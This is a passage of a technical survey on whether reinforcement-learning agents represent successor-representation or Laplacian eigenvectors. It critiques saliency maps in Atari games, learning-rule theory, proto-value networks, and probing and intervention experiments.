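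Keeping the leading eigenvectors of ΣΓ gives the exact minimum. (These are eigenvectors over pixels and are unrelated to the Laplacian.) For a linear function with weights g, the product is Σggᵀ, so the only pattern is Σg. Each pixel's value in the map is then its covariance with the output.

Take four pixels from an imaginary game, and a function that equals the key pixel plus five times the wall pixel:

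| Pixel | Variance | Weight in the function | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, visible in half of the screens | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Inventory icon, lit exactly when the key is gone | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Skull, moves independently of the key | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall, never changes | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The inventory icon is as prominent in the map as the key, even though the function doesn't depend on it, because the two always change together. The wall is missing because it is the same in every screen, even though changing it would affect the function's output most. A bright patch therefore shows that those pixels vary with the output, though the network may not use them, and a dark patch may mean only that nothing there ever changed.

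Gradients can also miss features because of saturation, which occurs when a feature matters but small changes to it barely affect the output. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) explains that gradient-based methods often need a reference input to avoid this. Hilton's method, as applied to Wayfarer, doesn't compare screens with one. A door that is always fully open or fully shut could therefore make a large difference to an eigenfunction and still have a gradient close to zero in both positions.

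### Two slow cars in Freeway

In Freeway, the player can only move up or down while cars cross the screen from side to side. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer with and without the inverse-dynamics task and mapped the smoothest non-constant eigenfunction each time. Without the task, the map highlighted the two slowest cars, but with it, the map highlighted only the strip along which the player moves.

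This fits the lamp example well. If nothing favours the player, the slowest cars should come first, and they did. Two cars with the same speed have patterns with equal eigenvalues, so one output can easily contain both. The correlation problem is also less serious here, because the player has little effect on where the cars are. The slowest two cars probably wouldn't stand out unless the eigenfunction responded to them.

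The result also suggests another explanation for the failure of Machado and colleagues in Freeway. Their network had to represent the cars to predict the next screen, so its eigenpurposes may have rewarded the agent for traffic it couldn't control. If so, looking further ahead would not have helped much.

Each map comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear how reliably the inverse-dynamics task has this effect. The map also shows that the eigenfunction depends on the player's height, but not how. Plotting the eigenfunction against height would show whether its value changes steadily across the road, as a map of the road should.

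### Doors and keys in Montezuma's Revenge

For Montezuma's Revenge, Lintunen and Machado combined all the eigenfunctions in one map by adding up their gradient products in step 3. They sorted the saved screens by room and drew separate maps for three of the first rooms. The highlighted areas included keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the score display. They argue that a change in any of these can affect how the agent makes progress, so the highlighted areas plausibly mark bottlenecks, which are transitions between weakly connected regions.

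The maps are consistent with this, but the method was likely to produce such a result anyway. Within one room, the walls, platforms and ladders look the same in every screen, so their variance is zero and they can't appear in the map, however the eigenfunctions respond to them. Only things that change can appear, and these are mostly keys, doors, enemies, gates, the score display and Panama Joe himself. Sorting the screens by room also removes the differences between rooms, which a map of the building should show.

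Many of the remaining features change together. When Panama Joe picks up a key, the key disappears from the room and the display at the top of the screen changes. The map would highlight both even if the network responded to only one. Skulls move and laser gates switch on and off by themselves, so their presence could mean that the inverse-dynamics task did not remove all exogenous variation.

The highlights also depend on the choice of screens, which come from the agent's own replay buffer. The buffer holds at most a million of the 50 million steps in a full training run. Rooms the agent rarely enters contribute few screens, and rooms it has never reached contribute none. The same buffer supplies the data for both the eigenfunctions and the maps, so a different agent in the same building could produce different highlights.

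An eigenfunction can be sensitive to the pixels of a door without dividing the environment into rooms. Its value could change when the door opens, yet have the same average on both sides. An eigenfunction could also separate two rooms perfectly by responding to the colour of their walls, and a map drawn for one room at a time would not show this.

Lintunen and Machado had already sorted the screens by room, so they could have tested the division directly by averaging each eigenfunction over the screens from each room and comparing the differences between rooms with the variation inside them. The paper doesn't report this comparison. If the smoothest eigenfunctions divide the building at its bottlenecks, the room averages should fall into groups that match the parts of the building on either side of a locked door or a dangerous crossing.

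## Whether ordinary deep agents contain these eigenvectors

Eigenvectors that an analyst computes from an agent's trajectories describe where the agent goes, not what it represents. Anything that moves from state to state has a transition matrix, and every transition matrix has eigenvectors. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something. Someone who tracked it for a week could estimate its transition matrix P, compute the second eigenvector and get a fair picture of the flat's rooms, even though the cleaner has no memory in which to store that picture.

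Some networks contain these eigenvectors because researchers trained them to. Examples are Wayfarer and the planner ALPS, for which Shehmar and colleagues used ALLO. Finding an eigenvector in such a network shows only that the training worked. If one appeared in a network trained only to earn reward or to predict what happens next, it would be evidence that the agent itself has something like a map.

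### Value learning

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Temporal-difference learning updates each state's value from the estimates for the states that follow, so errors spread along the agent's transitions. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out the consequences for a table of values under a fixed policy. If v is the true value function and the learning steps are very small, the error at time t is

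V(t) − v = exp(−t(I − γP)) (V(0) − v)

This shrinks each eigenvector's share of the error separately. A pattern with SR eigenvalue μ shrinks by a factor of exp(−t/μ), so the smoothest patterns last longest. In the six-state maze with γ = 0.9, 37% of the constant part of the error is left at t = 10, along with 10% of the part that follows the second eigenvector and less than 0.01% of everything else. (Lyle and Rowland rank the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues for P. Their formula implies a ranking by the eigenvalue itself, since the maze's roughest pattern, with an eigenvalue of −0.52, disappears first.)

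So the eigenvectors appear in the error, which goes to zero. Whether they appear there also depends on the learning rule. Monte Carlo learning, which averages complete returns, shrinks all patterns in the error at the same rate, so none stands out.

A deep agent predicts the value of a state as a weighted sum w · φ(s) of the features φ(s) in its last hidden layer. Lyle and Rowland prove that these features align with the smoothest eigenvectors if the network has a very large number of value outputs with fixed random weights and there is no reward. Under these conditions, the features also shrink towards zero. An ordinary agent with one value function has no such guarantee. If rewards are rare, it can predict values near zero by making w small, and its features then almost stop changing.

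Lyle and Rowland also simulated a four-room gridworld with 10 features and 20 value outputs, and allowed the weights to change during training. The feature they plotted soon resembled a smooth eigenvector, but later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, whose values change abruptly from state to state. An analyst would therefore have found a map only by looking early in training.

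### One prediction for every state

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a network that must predict the whole SR, one output per state, from only d features. This is an auxiliary task, a prediction the agent makes only to improve its features. They assumed that P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, that training samples all states equally, and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current features.

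Under temporal-difference learning, the features can stop changing only when they span an invariant subspace of P, a set of patterns that P maps into itself. The span of any d eigenvectors is invariant. Le Lan and colleagues prove that every such subspace is unstable except the span of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This nearly proves that the features converge to that span, and simulations with 30 random 50-state matrices were consistent with this.

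In the three-state ring, where not all the eigenvalues are real, two features rotate forever instead of settling on the constant pattern and the next smoothest one. The other two eigenvectors are a complex pair, so no real two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the constant pattern. Le Lan and colleagues also prove that all the representations on this orbit are equally good for learning values, averaged over random rewards, so an agent can evidently learn values from features that never converge.

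### Predicting one's own features

Many recent agents learn features by self-prediction. The network predicts its own features at the next state from those at the present one, with a loss of

E ‖ Tφ(s) − sg(φ(s′)) ‖²

where T is a small matrix and sg is the stop-gradient from ALLO. As with successor features, constant features would make this loss zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the features don't collapse in this way if T is always the best predictor for the current features, the stop-gradient is in place, and the learning steps are very small.

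They then assume that P is symmetric, that training samples all states equally and that the k features start out orthonormal. Under these assumptions, training never lowers the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ, where Φ has one row of features per state. If the features are eigenvectors, this sum equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so it is largest when the features span the same space as the k eigenvectors with the largest *absolute* eigenvalues. The constant pattern is always one of these k eigenvectors.

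The absolute value of the eigenvalue matters a good deal for a map. In the ten-state corridor, the half-wave has an eigenvalue of 0.951 for P and the most jagged pattern has −0.951. A pattern that flips sign at nearly every step is as easy to predict as one that hardly changes, so a self-predictive learner with two features would not favor the smooth one. In the six-state maze, the third feature would be the roughest pattern.

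A learner can also get stuck. Suppose an agent switches between two states with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.8. A single feature that starts near (1, −1) stays there, although the training objective is higher at (1, 1). Tang and colleagues give this example but claim that the feature ends on a pattern that isn't an eigenvector. Their own theorem rules this out, because the objective is 0 at those patterns and training can't lower the objective. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a similar method converges to the intended span, but it assumes that there are no negative eigenvalues, so a feature can't get stuck in this way.

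The table compares the subspaces these methods favour. It includes Tang and colleagues' version of self-prediction, which learns a second set of features by predicting backwards in time.

| Learning rule | Symmetric P | P not symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference, many fixed random outputs, no reward | Smoothest eigenvectors | The same if the eigenvalues are real |
| Temporal-difference, one output per state | Smoothest eigenvectors | The same if the eigenvalues are real, otherwise the features may never settle |
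| Monte Carlo, one output per state | Smoothest eigenvectors | Leading left singular vectors of the SR |
| Self-prediction | Eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues | No guarantee |
| Self-prediction in both directions | Eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues | Leading singular vectors of P, if its columns sum to 1 |

Practical agents depart from these assumptions in several ways, one of which is that they usually give the predictor the agent's action as well. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this case and finds a different objective, assuming that the matrices for the separate actions are symmetric and share their eigenvectors. The symmetry assumption fails even in the corridor, because stepping left a second time doesn't undo the first step.

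The larger gap is that Lyle and Rowland, Le Lan and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all let the features of each state change independently, like rows of a table. In a real network, changing one state's features usually changes those of other states too. All three analyses also assume a fixed policy. These results make it plausible that deep agents learn some spectral structure, but they don't predict which eigenvectors a given agent will contain.

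### Proto-value networks

In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) designed auxiliary tasks to make a large network learn these features. Each task defines a set of screens, and the network predicts the expected discounted number of future visits to that set under a uniform random policy. If each state had its own set, these predictions would be the SR. For an idealised version, they prove that the best features span the leading left singular vectors of the resulting matrix. These are the SR's eigenvectors when P is symmetric.

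In Atari games, a randomly initialised network defines each set by classifying every screen as in or out. The researchers tune a threshold so that each set contains a chosen share of screens. They train on recorded play but average the predictions over all possible next actions, so the target is the random policy regardless of who played the game. They conclude that the tasks depend only on the environment. The features still depend on how often each screen occurs in the recordings.

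The researchers trained proto-value networks without rewards on 46 games, froze the resulting features, and let an agent learn only a linear function of them from 3.75 million steps of play. In aggregate, this agent outperformed agents with four other kinds of frozen features, including self-predictive ones and those of an untrained network. It also beat DQN, a standard deep agent that had 50 million steps, in 13 of the 46 games. It scored 20.1 in Pong, compared with DQN's 11.5, but only 16.4 in Breakout, compared with DQN's 96.4. Features trained on the game's own reward, then frozen in the same way, did better than proto-value networks in 39 games. Each score for an individual game comes from only one set of pre-trained features.

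One of the ablations is awkward for a purely spectral explanation. For a table with symmetric P, Farebrother and colleagues prove that using all sets of a given size yields the same eigenvectors as using single states. Sets drawn by a hash function, which ignores what the screens look like, should therefore suit the theory well. They did better than an untrained network but much worse than the sets defined by random networks. The scores seem to depend heavily on grouping similar-looking screens together, which isn't part of the theorem. (A network may also simply find the hashed sets too hard to learn.)

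No one compared the features with eigenvectors. The evidence about their structure is a set of two-dimensional plots, each of a single playthrough, in which screens close together in time have similar features. Smooth eigenvectors would produce this pattern, but so would many other slowly changing functions of the screen.

### Probing for an eigenvector

A more direct method is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's features that matches a chosen target as closely as possible. If the features span the first ten eigenvectors, a probe can recover each one exactly. But the features could be any rotation of the ten, so the network needn't represent the smoothest eigenvector separately from the tenth. Gomez and colleagues designed ALLO to remove this ambiguity.

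A subspace can also match the eigenvectors for trivial reasons. Suppose an agent in the six-state maze has six features, each equal to 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1) recovers the second eigenvector perfectly, but all the information about the door comes from the weights, which the analyst supplied. The same features would yield the eigenvectors of any other six-state maze. With fewer features than states, some overlap still arises by chance. Le Lan and colleagues measure the distance between subspaces on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random d-dimensional subspace of n states has an average distance of 1 − d/n. With 50 states, that is 0.94 for 3 features but only 0.5 for 25.

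If some states were held out when fitting the probe, the six-feature agent would fail the test, because the probe can't set weights for states left out of the fit. An agent that represents only its coordinates would still pass. In the ten-state corridor, position measured from the middle has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the second eigenvector. A better test would use an environment where coordinates and eigenvectors differ more, such as the hairpin maze, where neighbouring hallways can be a long walk apart.

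Even a fair probe can't show that the agent uses the combination of features the probe finds, because the layers that choose the action might give that combination no weight.

### Changing the representation

Testing whether an agent uses a map requires changing the representation and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the map predicts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for plans instead of eigenvectors. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and has no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained probes for two concepts, roughly where the agent will move and where it will push the boxes. They used the probes' weights to alter the agent's internal activity so that it would follow a different plan, and repeated this with randomly initialised probes as a control. The table gives the success rates.

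| Plan altered | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the control, random probes also often redirected the agent, though their success rates varied widely. The trained probes redirected it much more reliably, so the agent very probably uses these representations to act.

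A limited literature search found no comparable test or direct probe for SR or Laplacian eigenvectors in an agent trained for reward. The large experiments that accompany the theory measure agents' scores instead. Lyle and Rowland compared auxiliary tasks on Atari games. Tang and colleagues compared one-way and two-way self-prediction on 30 tasks in 3D environments and found that the two methods did about equally well overall.

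The Sokoban experiment could be adapted to the six-state maze. Suppose a trained agent is in state 5 and heads for a reward in state 6. An experimenter could shift its features along the probe's direction until the decoded value of the second eigenvector changed from −1 to 1, the value in the far left of the maze. If the agent uses the eigenvector to tell which room it is in, it should then move as if it had to reach the door. Shifts of the same size in random directions, or along the direction of a probe for plain coordinates, shouldn't have this effect.

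Repeating the test during training would also be useful. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a suitable schedule for navigation agents, in which copies of the network are frozen at 36 points in training and each copy is tested for 50 episodes with a shortcut open and 50 with it closed. Opening a shortcut changes the eigenvectors, so comparing the copies could show whether the agent's features change with them, and whether this happens before or after the agent learns to take the shortcut.
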